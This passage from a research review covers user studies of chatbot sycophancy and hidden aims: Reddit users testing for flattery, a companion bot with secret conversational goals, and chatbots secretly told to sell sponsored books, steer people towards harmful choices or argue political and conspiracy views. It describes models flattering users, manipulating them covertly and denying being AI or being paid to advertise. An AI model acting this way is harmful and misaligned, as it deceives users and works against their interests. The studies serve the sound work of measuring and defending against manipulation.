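| Posing as a licensed counsellor | 22 | 8 | 2 |
| Inventing academic references | 11 | 13 | 2 |

The difference between the scenarios makes sense, because somebody may well have told a chatbot to play a counsellor, whereas a language model can invent references without anyone wanting it to. Participants' explanations reflected this distinction. One accused the company of "intentionally" making the model behave as it did, while another thought the behaviour might be a "technical issue".

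Six people blamed the user in the flattery scenario, and one said users "just blindly trust" the model. Others divided the blame or couldn't decide. One thought both the model and the company were responsible, but that a disclaimer put the company in a "grey area". The researchers adapted the manipulative replies from real incidents but did not try to establish whether anyone had intended the behaviour, so these answers are hard to mark right or wrong.

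Participants also disagreed about whether the chatbot had motives at all. Some thought it was trying to persuade them, and others said it was only predicting text. A third group accepted that it had no inner life but still described its answers in terms of care or desire. Shi and colleagues suggest that people who deny a chatbot any motives may resist its influence but miss subtle cues. The researchers didn't test this in their interviews, and they found no clear link between how well participants thought they understood AI and how much manipulation they recognised.

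### How Reddit users test for flattery

On forums, people raise the subject unprompted. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum with 11.2 million members. They searched for 73 words and phrases related to sycophancy and collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from July to December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they paraphrased every post they cited.

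Many users judged what a chatbot was after by looking for certain phrases, such as "Beautiful" or "Perfect" at the start of an answer and "Would you like me to..." at the end. The opening compliment is a reasonable clue, but the closing offer is a poor one because plain answers often end that way too.

A better test is to give the chatbot a bad idea on purpose. One user who relied on ChatGPT for a startup proposed weak business plans to see whether it would object, and reported that it supported everything regardless of merit. An assistant trying to be accurate should have criticised the weak plans. Another user noticed that ChatGPT always gave way when contradicted, even when the user was wrong. Researchers use a similar test when they reply "Are you sure?" to a correct answer.

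Some users compared ChatGPT with books, web searches or other chatbots, and found that Claude or Gemini criticised work that ChatGPT had praised. This shows that the chatbots differ, but the harsher one isn't necessarily more accurate. The startup user moved to Grok and was pleased when it called an offensive joke rude, but that is better evidence that Grok is blunt than that it judges business plans well.

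Others rephrased a question to see whether the answer changed. A changed answer can be a sign of flattery if it follows the user's apparent wishes, but chatbots also contradict themselves for other reasons, as ChatGPT did when Frankish asked about Balzac's wedding.

Users' memories are a weak basis for comparing versions of a chatbot. One user wrote that the April release of GPT-4o had been objective and that versions after May became too agreeable. But in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o for being too flattering. Unless the user meant the version that replaced it, they remembered the change in the wrong direction.

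Unlike most laboratory tests, these home-made tests use the finished product, often with its memory of the user switched on. This is an advantage because a profile of the user tends to make models more agreeable, so a user may see flattery that a test without a profile would miss.

Some users do receive extravagant praise. In the chat logs examined in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), more than a third of the chatbots' messages gave the user or their ideas grand significance. One told a user that their insight was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". The study concerns people whose chats had spiralled into delusion, so the proportion is presumably lower in ordinary use.

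### Whether flattery was designed in

Many of the Reddit users believed that OpenAI had made ChatGPT agreeable on purpose, to keep people using it and paying for it. One compared ChatGPT to social media sites that hold users' attention even when this harms them. Another abandoned a project after concluding that ChatGPT's encouragement was intentional people-pleasing, and felt foolish for having trusted it.

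The most specific evidence was an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and preferences and "match the user's vibe", which one user said came from GPT-4o's system prompt. Noshin and colleagues quote the passage but don't report checking it. If it is genuine, OpenAI asked the model to imitate users' manner, which might also lead it to agree with them. But the passage doesn't mention praise or agreement, and a model can match a user's tone while telling them they are wrong. Models also flatter users in tests with no system prompt.

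OpenAI has published rules against sycophancy for its models and withdrew its most notoriously flattering one, which counts against the idea that it wanted as much flattery as possible. More plausibly, a company that releases a flattering model has allowed a fault it could probably have reduced. Developers choose the training data and decide which models to release, and some models almost never agree with mistaken claims. The company may even have tolerated the fault because users came back for more, but establishing that would take evidence from inside the company.

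Other users said that flattery is a side effect of rewarding answers people like, which is the explanation most researchers favour. Noshin and colleagues estimate that only about 0.05% of the discussion mentioned reinforcement learning from human feedback as the cause. Their estimate relies on keywords, so it could miss people who expressed the idea in plainer language.

A few blamed users. One argued that everybody shapes ChatGPT by chatting with it, so one person's taste for affirmation leads it to flatter somebody else. This is partly true, because people's ratings influence training, but a model doesn't carry one user's tastes directly from a chat to the next user.

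Some people on the forum had almost the opposite complaint. Noshin and Sultana (2026), in *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT*, analysed the same posts and found users who thought ChatGPT was blaming them or pushing a political view. One had asked for research on both sides of a contested question. ChatGPT said there was none on the conservative side, then dismissed the studies the user found as outdated, although its own sources were older. This is good evidence of a double standard in that conversation but weaker evidence of a political aim, since a model defending its first answer could have done the same on any topic.

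Another user said ChatGPT kept twisting their words when they corrected it and repeatedly sent links to a mental health crisis line. Noshin and Sultana interpret the links as the chatbot suggesting that the user had mental health problems. But a safety feature that reacts to signs of distress could also have produced them, and the user had no way to tell which explanation was right.

### A companion chatbot with secret goals

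Researchers usually can't check people's suspicions about commercial chatbots against the system prompt. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, solved this problem by building their own companion chatbot, Day. Twenty-two adults chatted with it over several weeks, exchanging an average of 168 messages each. They knew that Day was an AI that imitated a person, but not that it had goals for their conversations.

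Before each chat, an AI model read everything the participant and Day had said to each other. It then wrote a psychological profile of the participant, tactics for talking to them, memories to bring up and several goals. One goal was to understand the roots of a participant's guilt and how it affected their relationships. A second model received this material and wrote Day's replies. It had standing instructions to act as the user's best friend, deny being an AI, say when it was bored and press people who gave short answers.

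Day also had two strategies: exploring a few topics in depth, and moving between topics to discover new things about the person. The researchers switched every conversation from depth to discovery on July 22 and back a month later, regardless of what participants had been saying. Eighteen of the 22 participants talked to both versions.

In the interviews that followed, participants went through their own chats and then read excerpts from other people's. After that, the interviewer showed them Day's profile of them, along with its tactics, memories and goals.

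Half of the participants (11) said that Day had sometimes seemed to have "its own agenda", mainly because it asked so many questions. A student of Korean literature felt "pushed" and needed time to relax. A business student said she was just responding to Day, "who had more control". They were right that Day had an agenda and that it involved getting them to talk about themselves.

People were less accurate about particular moments. When one man tried to drop a topic, Day answered, "Come on, that's it? I'm invested now..." He was startled because he didn't expect a tool to resist. But Day's instructions included an almost identical line as an example of what to say to someone who seemed uninterested.

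A woman who had mentioned trauma took Day's claim to be "bored" as a sign of resilience, although the chatbot had been instructed to say it was bored. Another participant believed Day had learned not to probe further, but the discovery version was never meant to probe. Some people attributed changes in Day's behaviour to an off day.

Yun and colleagues report that seeing the chatbot's written goals changed how all 22 participants viewed their chats, though they don't say how many were surprised. One surprised participant, who worked in machine learning, said, "I had no clue Day would have conversational goals." Yet he had deliberately given answers that would help Day capture his values, which suggests he had understood what the researchers wanted, even though he didn't expect the chatbot to have written goals of its own.

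Reactions to the reveal varied widely. The literature student decided Day had been "the mastermind of our conversation". The man Day had startled was glad the goals kept it from being a "wet blanket", but would rather not have known about them, because he would keep looking for "hooks". An accounting consultant said it didn't matter at all, since nobody needs to know how a vacuum cleaner works to use one. Her answer seems to conflict with the claim that the reveal changed everyone's view.

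Eleven participants looked back more critically at moments when Day had seemed to adapt to them. Three laughed at themselves for changing their own behaviour to try to influence it. Most (16) still thought that Day had responded to them, with some reason, since its replies drew on a profile of each person and it had instructions to match their language. Participants also kept saying that Day "wanted depth", which is a fair description of the first strategy.

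Eleven of the 22 participants brought up an agenda in a loosely structured interview, but others may have suspected one without mentioning it, so this is not a 50% hit rate. There is also no false-alarm rate, because every participant talked to a version of Day with goals. A version that asked just as many questions but had no written goals might have seemed equally pushy.

### Which theories are right

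The theories fall into four types, which explain a chatbot's behaviour by its training or mechanism, the company, the users or the chatbot's own character. The verdicts below are based on the tests of models and, for Day, on its instructions.

| Type | Theory | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training or mechanism | It flatters because training rewards agreement | Right | Raters often prefer agreement, though training on example answers also contributes |
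| Training or mechanism | It only predicts text | Half right | This describes how it writes, but training and instructions still give it consistent tendencies |
| Company | The company built in flattery to keep people hooked | Half right | Developers make choices that affect flattery, but there is little evidence that they planned it |
| Company | It recommends products because someone is advertising | Half right | Most tested models favoured a sponsor when prompted, but models also prefer some brands without one |
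| Users | Users made it a flatterer | Half right | Ratings and personal profiles can increase agreement, but developers decide how to use them |
| Character | It has its own agenda | Half right | Day had goals, but only because the researchers set it up to have them |
| Character | It praises people out of kindness | Wrong | Models can praise bad decisions, and training explains this without any kindness |
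| Character | It got bored or had an off day | Wrong | Day followed an instruction to say it was bored, and the researchers changed its strategy by date |
| Character | It is neutral and has no slant | Wrong | Tests found that some models favour certain brands, cultures or sponsors |

Users with the half-right theories tend to notice a real pattern but attribute it to the wrong cause, or to only one of several. They may still predict the chatbot's behavior well. For example, a user who wrongly believes that OpenAI planned ChatGPT's flattery will be just as careful with its praise as one who knows about preference training.

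These studies can't establish how common any of the theories is. Shi and colleagues recruited through social media and interviewed many students of computing and related subjects. Yun and colleagues recruited through personal contacts, and their participants were mostly well educated and aged 20 to 54, with an average age of 24. Both groups of participants probably knew more about AI than the average user, although the machine-learning specialist's surprise suggests that knowing the technology doesn't always help.

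Taking part in a study may also have changed how people behaved. Day's users received about $37 and knew that others might read their messages. Half of them deliberately tested what Day could do. Someone who uses a companion chatbot for comfort may be less likely to look for an agenda.

The Reddit sample is far larger, with 54,014 users, but its members are younger, more Western and more comfortable with technology than the general public. The search terms also favoured people already discussing flattery or bias. Someone who had never noticed ChatGPT flattering them would have had little reason to write a post the search could find.

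## Experiments in which the chatbot is secretly selling

Other researchers have given shopping assistants secret aims, as Yun and colleagues did with Day. Participants' beliefs are easier to score in the shopping experiments because participants can name the products they think the assistant was promoting.

In January and February 2026, Salvi and colleagues had 2,012 Americans choose an e-book from a catalogue of 5,495 popular titles. All participants read e-books regularly, and three-quarters used AI assistants at least a few times a week. They expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, without telling most participants. Someone unaffected by promotion would therefore pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

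### Five versions of the bookshop

Each participant used one of five versions of the shop:

- Search: an ordinary search page, with two sponsored books at the top of every ten results.
- Neutral chat: a chatbot that offered five books at a time, with the sponsored one first but all five in their original catalogue descriptions.
- Persuasive chat: the same layout, but the system prompt told the model to write its own descriptions, "strongly nudge" people towards the sponsored book and never mention the sponsorship.
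- Labelled chat: similar sales instructions, but the researchers warned participants that the chatbot would promote some products, and a "Sponsored" label appeared beside them.
- Subtle chat: the model had to sell the sponsored book without the user noticing.

The chat versions ran on five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The last three columns of the table concern what participants noticed.

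| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias | Books they named that were sponsored | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chat | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive chat | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Labelled chat | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Subtle chat | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference to what people chose, and the gap of 4.4 points could be chance. Instructing the chatbot to sell made a much larger difference. With persuasive chat, 34 more people in every 100 chose sponsored books than with neutral chat. This difference fell to 14 in every 100 when the model had to be subtle to avoid notice.

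### How the models sold

Salvi and colleagues checked the models' book descriptions for eleven sales techniques. In persuasive chat, the models almost always used superlatives or emotional language for the sponsored book but not for the other four. They rarely made outright false claims.

The techniques most closely associated with a sale were adding caveats to the other books, such as "it's not for everyone", and describing them with a flat line that read like a genre label. Linking the sponsored book to the reader's tastes was also associated with more sales. These are only associations, because the models chose their own techniques in each conversation. Praise may have worked too, but it was so common that there were few conversations without it for comparison.

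A reader who studied only the recommended book's description would have missed much of this. The length of the descriptions was a better clue. On average, the sponsored book's description was 67 words longer in persuasive chat and 29 words longer in subtle chat, even though the prompt for subtle chat had asked for similar lengths.

This may help explain why asking for a comparison table worked so well in Maier and colleagues' flight tests. A table has to describe every option under the same headings, so the unsponsored ones are harder to neglect. It also protects users who haven't noticed anything.

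### Where detection fails

After choosing a book, participants answered the question "Did you notice any bias in the AI shopping assistant recommendations?" (or "search interface", for those who had used the search page). Those who said yes picked the books they thought it had favoured. The detection score is the share of the books they picked that were sponsored, and anyone who said no scored zero.

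In persuasive chat, 22.3% of people said yes, and on average 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored:

0.223 × 0.801 ≈ 0.179, or 17.9%

(In some other rows the product is slightly off, because Salvi and colleagues averaged each column across the five models separately.)

Users failed mostly at noticing the bias, and naming the sponsored books was easier. If everyone who reported bias had named only sponsored books, the score would have risen only to 22.3%. If everyone had reported bias and named books as accurately as this group did, the score would have been 80.1%.

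The score exaggerates the failure, however, because it counts participants who said no as having noticed nothing. A participant who noticed nothing but said yes and picked one book at random would score 20% on average, which is higher than the real participants scored in persuasive chat. Those who said no had no chance to guess, so the score partly measures how willing participants were to accuse the assistant.

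The experiment also has no true false-alarm rate, because every version promoted something. Neutral chat comes closest, since its descriptions didn't favour any book. In that version, 10.7% of people reported bias. If all of them were mistaken, persuasive chat gives:

d′ = z(0.223) − z(0.107) = −0.76 + 1.24 = 0.48

For subtle chat, d′ is only 0.19. Both are far below the 1.68 of Ben, the moderately good observer in the invented example earlier.

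Some of the people who suspected neutral chat may have been right, because it always listed the sponsored book first and they named sponsored books more often than chance. The real false-alarm rate could therefore be lower, but even at 5%, the d′ for persuasive chat would be only about 0.9. Search users who reported bias did little better than chance at naming the sponsored books, so most of them had probably reacted to something else.

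People were not significantly more likely to report bias in subtle chat than in neutral chat. But 68.0% of the books named by those who reported bias in subtle chat were sponsored, so a few people did notice the promotion.

Two features of the set-up may have pushed the results in opposite directions. Participants had agreed to studies that might deceive them, which could have made them more suspicious than ordinary shoppers. The persuasive and subtle prompts told the model that users had consented to deception, which may have made it promote products more readily than it would in a real shop.

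### Why the label did so little

The share of people who chose a sponsored book was 61.2% without the "Sponsored" label and warning, and 55.5% with them. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a 15-point fall to a 4-point rise. This doesn't show that labels have no effect, but the chatbot was clearly still able to sell sponsored books with this label and warning in place.

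Only 39.9% of people reported bias even after the researchers had told them about the promotion. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants saw the label but didn't connect it to the chatbot's arguments. If so, a person can know that a book is sponsored and still take the chatbot's enthusiastic description of it as honest advice.

Another explanation is that many people didn't consider an openly declared promotion to be "bias", because after reading a warning and seeing a label they may have felt that the assistant had hidden nothing. If so, the score of 35.1% understates how many people knew what the chatbot was doing. The same doubt applies less strongly to the other versions. Some people in persuasive chat may have noticed that the assistant was pushing one book without considering it bias. Asking directly whether the assistant was trying to sell particular books would have tested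 goal attribution better.

The chatbot's own words may also have weakened the label. Models in the labelled version occasionally presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

### What people did when they learned the truth

Before learning about the sponsored books, participants could keep their choice or exchange it for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between versions. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone decide again.

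In persuasive chat, the share who kept their book fell from 37.6% to 32.4%. Twenty-six people, about one in six of those who had kept a book, switched to the dollar, while five switched the other way. The share also fell by about 5 points in the labelled and subtle versions and by 3.2 points in neutral chat. The 1.2-point fall in search could be chance. Salvi and colleagues had predicted no change in any of the versions they ran first.

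They interpret people's loyalty to their books as evidence that the models had really convinced them. That is possible, but the participants also had little to regret. The sponsored book was chosen at random from five in the catalogue that matched their request, and the whole catalogue came from lists of readers' favourites. In Wu and colleagues' tests, by contrast, the sponsored flight cost about twice as much as the alternative, so a traveller who learned about that would have a much better reason to change their mind. About two-thirds of the readers had also already taken the dollar, so they had no book to give up.

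The drop in the labelled chat condition is harder to interpret, because those participants already knew about the sponsorship. Salvi and colleagues take it as a sign that participants hadn't fully registered the labels. But their explanation to participants presented the experiment as a study of manipulation by AI, and that description alone could put someone off a book. The drop in the neutral chat condition supports this second explanation, since that chatbot hadn't tried to persuade anybody.

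### When people are looking for a sales pitch

Participants in an earlier experiment detected the promotion much more often. Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, studied 528 people in Britain. Participants could spend ten minutes asking a GPT-4 assistant about two Haruki Murakami novels, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*. The system prompt told the assistant to subtly favour one novel without lying. Participants then said which book they would buy, but didn't buy it.

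Despite the paper's title, 61% of participants said the assistant had tried to influence their choice, and 96% of those correctly named the book it was promoting. Guessing between two books would give the right answer half the time, so few of them can have been guessing.

Several differences could explain why this figure is so much higher than the 22.3% in persuasive chat:

- The instructions said that the assistant served a seller who preferred to sell some books over others.
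- The question asked directly about influence, not about bias.
- Correct answers earned a £2 bonus.
- There were only two books to compare, and the assistant mentioned the favoured one about 15 times and the other about nine times.

The warning probably isn't the whole explanation, because the labelled chat also came with a warning and 60% of its users still reported no bias. The direct question and the bonus probably mattered too.

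The two teams also differed in how they scored people who noticed nothing. Werner and colleagues counted half of these people as correct, because they would have guessed the right book half the time. This raised their overall figure to 78%. A similar allowance for lucky guesses would raise Salvi and colleagues' score for persuasive chat from 17.9% to about 33%, compared with 20% for pure guessing. The readers in Salvi and colleagues' experiment still do worse, but the gap is smaller than in the published scores.

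Werner and colleagues did not include a neutral assistant, which they considered unnecessary because its sales would fall between those of the two biased ones. That is reasonable for measuring sales, but a neutral assistant was still needed to measure how well people detect bias. People who had just read that the assistant worked for a seller might have accused a neutral one too, so the 61% is a hit rate with no false-alarm rate to compare it with.

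Users can recognise that a chatbot is selling and still be influenced by it. Reversing the assistant's preference would have changed the choice of about 36% of participants. The effect was also significant among those who had noticed the sales pitch, and there was only weak evidence that it was smaller for them. Some of them may have found the pitch's reasons good.

### Seeing the brand and missing the advertisement

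In the book experiments, all participants knew they were choosing a product. *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) instead inserted advertisements into everyday tasks such as planning a weekend away or drafting a cover letter. Its 179 American participants believed the study was about chatbots' personalities.

One group used an ordinary chatbot with no advertisements. For the others, the system identified the topic of the conversation, built a profile of the user from their messages and picked a relevant brand. It then prompted the model to mention the brand "subtly and smoothly" and link to its website. One of these groups also saw a small "Sponsored" link under each reply that contained an advertisement. Conversations with advertisements averaged about eight product mentions.

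Depending on the version, between 67% and 88% of people who received advertisements noticed products or brands in the replies. Fewer of them recognised the mentions as advertising. One participant noticed Coursera and LinkedIn but assumed the chatbot mentioned them because they were popular and trustworthy. Some mistook the advertisers' links for references, and one wrote that the chatbot "seemed to pull information from credible sources". When GPT-4o wrote the replies, people rated the version with unlabelled advertisements as more credible than the version with none.

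These participants saw the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion about the chatbot's aim. Some of the readers who reported no bias in persuasive chat may have done the same. They could have noticed that the assistant favored one book and taken this for a sincere recommendation.

About half of the participants who had the "Sponsored" link said they hadn't noticed it, and a handful clicked on it. Many more asked the chatbot about the advertisements or told it to stop. One user asked whether it was a "spokesbot" for a brand it had mentioned three times. Asking is not a reliable test, though, since another participant reported that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise.

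About 35% of participants thought they could tell if a chatbot had instructions to advertise, another 35% thought they couldn't, and the rest said it would depend. Some experienced users recognised the advertising at once because, as one explained, most chatbots didn't advertise. That clue has become less useful now that ChatGPT carries advertisements.

Unlike the book experiments, this study had a version with nothing to sell. All participants also rated how far they agreed that the chatbot was "advertising or marketing content". Comparing the ratings of people who were and weren't shown advertisements would give both a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. The share who noticed brands can't replace this comparison, because ordinary chatbots mention brands too. Each combination of version and model also had only around 30 people.

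Two of the researchers later described the work for general readers in the article *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026). The title fits their finding about advertisements but not their finding about brands, since most people did notice the brands.

### Advertisements in real assistants

Advertising in commercial assistants mostly differs from what these experiments tested. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) found no publicly documented commercial system that openly auctions places inside a chatbot's generated text. ChatGPT's advertisements appear below the answer with a label, and OpenAI (2026) says they don't influence the answer. The experiments therefore show how users might fare if a company secretly told its assistant to sell, rather than how they fare with ChatGPT today.

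There is still little evidence from real use. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examined who sees advertisements on the free and cheaper versions of ChatGPT, but seeing an advertisement doesn't mean recognising it as one. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads Drops Sponsored Label For Ad Label* (2026), OpenAI changed the word "Sponsored" to "Ad" in June and moved the label from the top left of the box to the right of each advertisement. Nobody appears to have published a study comparing how well users recognised advertisements before and after a change like this.

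Users' suspicions may also be changing. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026, according to its announcement, though Maier and colleagues give a January date. Salvi and colleagues also began testing the labelled and subtle versions on February 9, so their participants had hardly any experience of advertisements in ChatGPT. Salvi and colleagues expect detection to improve as people become more aware that chatbots can sell.

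A visible label could also mislead users into assuming that everything outside the labelled box is independent. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a test of 12 models on 33 medical cases written by doctors. A clearly labelled drug advertisement raised the share of answers that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. The test shows that labelling an advertisement doesn't by itself keep it from influencing a model's answer, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT's advertisements have this effect.

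## Experiments with other hidden aims, from bad advice to politics

In the bookshop experiments, people who didn't notice the sales pitch risked nothing worse than getting a slightly less suitable book. Other researchers have given chatbots hidden aims that could do more damage, such as steering people towards a scam or an unhealthy way of coping with a problem.

### Bad advice about money and feelings

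Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, randomly assigned 233 people to financial or emotional scenarios. They recruited participants through WeChat, a Chinese social media app, and Prolific, a British site that pays people to take part in research. The financial scenarios were about choosing a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop. The emotional ones were about low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work.

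Each scenario had a ready-made question from an imaginary user and four possible answers, one good and three harmful. In the financial scenarios, the harmful options were a product that probably didn't exist, one that went beyond the user's needs and budget, and one with a low starting price but a subscription that would eventually exceed the budget. In the emotional scenarios, the good option was to deal with the problem actively and seek support. The harmful ones were to avoid the problem, vent about it without reflecting, or blame oneself.

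Participants rated the four options, discussed them with an assistant for at least ten turns, and rated them again. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and came in three versions. The neutral version had instructions to give unbiased help. The manipulative version had the hidden aim of steering the user towards one particular harmful option. It earned 100 points for success, 50 if the user chose a different harmful option and none if the user chose the good one. The third version had the same aim plus a list of manipulation tactics, such as flattery, guilt and false urgency.

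| Scenarios | Assistant | Changes for the worse | Called it helpful | Voiced suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | Neutral | 28.3% | 97.5% | 0 of 40 (0%) |
| Financial | Manipulative | 61.4% | 86.8% | 5 of 38 (13.2%) |
| Financial | Manipulative, with tactics | 59.6% | 78.9% | 11 of 38 (28.9%) |
| Emotional | Neutral | 12.8% | 87.2% | 1 of 39 (2.6%) |
| Emotional | Manipulative | 42.3% | 86.5% | 3 of 37 (8.1%) |
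| Emotional | Manipulative, with tactics | 41.5% | 75.6% | 4 of 41 (9.8%) |

A change for the worse means that a participant's favourite option went from the good one to a harmful one, or from one harmful option to another, so some of these people already favoured a harmful option before the assistant said anything. The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two financial figures, which would make the gap somewhat smaller. The manipulative assistants also made people less likely to improve their choices. In the financial scenarios, 31.7% of decisions changed for the better with the neutral assistant and about 5% with either manipulative one.

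The list of tactics made almost no difference to people's decisions, so a company wouldn't need expertise in psychology to do this. However, all the decisions were hypothetical and the products had no brand names. People spending their own money might have checked more carefully.

### How many people suspected something

Between 76% and 87% of people who talked to a manipulative assistant called it helpful. Sabour and colleagues take this as a sign that participants were largely unaware of its intent, but someone can find an assistant helpful and still suspect it has an ulterior motive. In the financial scenarios, participants found the manipulative version with tactics significantly less helpful than the neutral one, so some had evidently noticed that its help was poorer, whatever they thought the reason was.

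The last column of the table gives more direct evidence. At the end of the study, participants described their overall impressions in their own words. The researchers counted the answers that mentioned signs of influence, such as a feeling that the assistant had an ulterior motive.

Because some participants had a neutral assistant, the study provides both a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, and so a value for d′, the measure of how well people tell the two kinds of assistant apart. For the emotional scenarios, using the manipulative assistant without the list of tactics:

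d′ = z(3/37) − z(1/39) = −1.40 + 1.95 = 0.55

This d′ is close to the 0.48 for the persuasive chat in the bookshop, but it is based on remarks by four people. If one more person had suspected the neutral assistant, d′ would have been 0.23. If nobody had, it would have been about 0.9, with the same half-case adjustment as for Ana. The difference between 8.1% and 2.6% was not statistically significant, so participants may not have been able to tell these two assistants apart.

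Participants did better in the financial scenarios. Nobody voiced suspicion of the neutral assistant there, so the half-case adjustment is needed again. With that adjustment, d′ is about 1.2 for the simpler manipulative assistant and 1.7 for the one with tactics, compared with about 0.5 for both in the emotional scenarios.

All these figures probably understate how many people were suspicious, because nobody asked them whether they were. A participant who had wondered about the assistant's motives might have written about its speed or its friendly tone instead. Others may have thought it rude to accuse the researchers' software of cheating. Werner and colleagues, who asked directly and paid for correct answers, found that 61% of people were suspicious.

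Relying on unprompted remarks can also understate how well people tell assistants apart. Suppose that 40% of people suspect a manipulative assistant and 20% suspect a neutral one, but only a quarter of them mention it. The researchers would then record 10% and 5%, and d′ would fall from 0.59 to 0.36. An advantage of this method over a direct question is that it can't put the idea of manipulation into anyone's head.

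Only 23 people with a manipulative assistant voiced suspicion, which is too few to tell reliably whether they made better decisions than the rest.

### Hidden aims that are good for the user

Some hidden aims are meant to benefit the user. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) compared such aims with harmful ones in a study of 1,035 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns.

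Two-thirds of the participants had an assistant with a hidden aim, and the remaining third had one without. The hidden aims came in pairs, one harmful and one "prosocial". With a lonely user, for example, the harmful version encouraged emotional reliance on the chatbot, while the prosocial version encouraged the user to look for support from other people. With a user considering a purchase, the harmful version steered them towards spending and sponsored options, while the prosocial version pointed out cheaper ones.

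Before and after the conversation, participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100. For the investing question, the statement was that putting in more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments. Assistants with harmful aims moved ratings by about 10 points in the intended direction. Those with prosocial aims had no reliable effect, and those without a hidden aim moved ratings by 1.4 points on average. Giving the assistant a profile of the user made no significant difference.

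This doesn't mean that people are easier to lead astray than to help. Shen and colleagues suggest that many participants already agreed with what the prosocial assistants argued for, so their views had less room to change. Some of the "harmful" changes are also debatable. For lonely users, the statement was that AI can provide emotional or mental health support, which a sensible person might well believe.

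The questionnaire was almost ideal for studying how people judge an assistant's goals. After the conversation, participants rated whether the assistant had good intentions, whether it was pushing them towards a harmful decision, whether it was pushing them towards a beneficial one, and how far it had a hidden incentive. But the paper reports only changes in belief, not these ratings.

The ratings would be worth publishing. They cover about 690 people whose assistant had a hidden aim and 345 whose assistant had none, so they could give much firmer hit and false-alarm rates than Sabour and colleagues' handful of remarks. They could also show whether people who notice they are being steered can tell if it is in their interest. However, rating scales suggest possible motives to participants. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* avoided this problem by asking participants to say in their own words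 what the assistant was trying to achieve.

Shen and colleagues also ran several existing automated tests for manipulation and persuasion on the conversations. Scores for manipulative language had almost no relation to how much people's beliefs changed. Only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated with belief change, and the correlation was weak (0.14). If users judge language the way these tests do, someone who watches for guilt trips and pressure could easily miss the conversations that change their mind the most.

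### Eight weeks of covert political argument

A single study session may not show what happens when people use the same chatbot for months. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a much longer experiment with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot. A third did the same, then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

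Eight weeks of covert argument moved people's attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a question with two possible answers. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

This experiment is evidence against the assumption that an unnoticed aim must be powerful because people can't resist what they haven't seen. But its headline results concern attitudes and don't show how many participants noticed what the chatbot was doing. If hardly anyone did, the aim had little effect even though it went unnoticed. If many did, they may have discounted the arguments, and the result is much weaker evidence about aims that stay hidden.

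The two kinds of persuasion differed in opportunity as well as secrecy. The open conversation was devoted to persuading the user, while the covert chatbot had to wait for the policy to come up, which would have happened rarely with someone who mainly wanted help with recipes and emails. The covert chatbot may therefore have had little effect because it made few arguments, even if each one worked quite well.

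A fairer test of secrecy keeps the conversation the same and changes only what users know. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling users that a chatbot intended to persuade them made it less persuasive on all 60 British policy issues tested. This suggests that hiding the aim does help a chatbot persuade users who are already discussing the subject.

The effect of an open conversation may not last, either. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the effect of AI persuasion fell from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. If the 21 points faded by the same proportion, about 3 would be left, which is still more than the covert chatbot achieved, but by a much smaller margin.

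Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with openly persuasive chatbots probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force people to sit through such a conversation. That seems right for people who rarely discuss politics with a chatbot, but it applies less to users who ask one how to vote, because they bring up the subject themselves.

This may help explain why the bookshop's persuasive chatbot changed so many people's choices in a single session. The readers had come for a recommendation, and probably few had strong opinions about the books on offer. In the political experiment, people already had a view and hadn't asked anyone to change it.

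People may also think well of a chatbot that is misleading them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The chatbot was instructed to argue either for the theory or against it. Both kinds of chatbot changed people's beliefs substantially. Participants rated the chatbot that argued for the theory as more informative and collaborative, and reported greater trust in AI after talking to it.

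Anyone who judged a chatbot's honesty by how informative and cooperative it seemed would, on average, have preferred the less honest one. The models could lie in this experiment, and telling them to give only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting conspiracies. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote a conspiracy.

### Why money raises more suspicion

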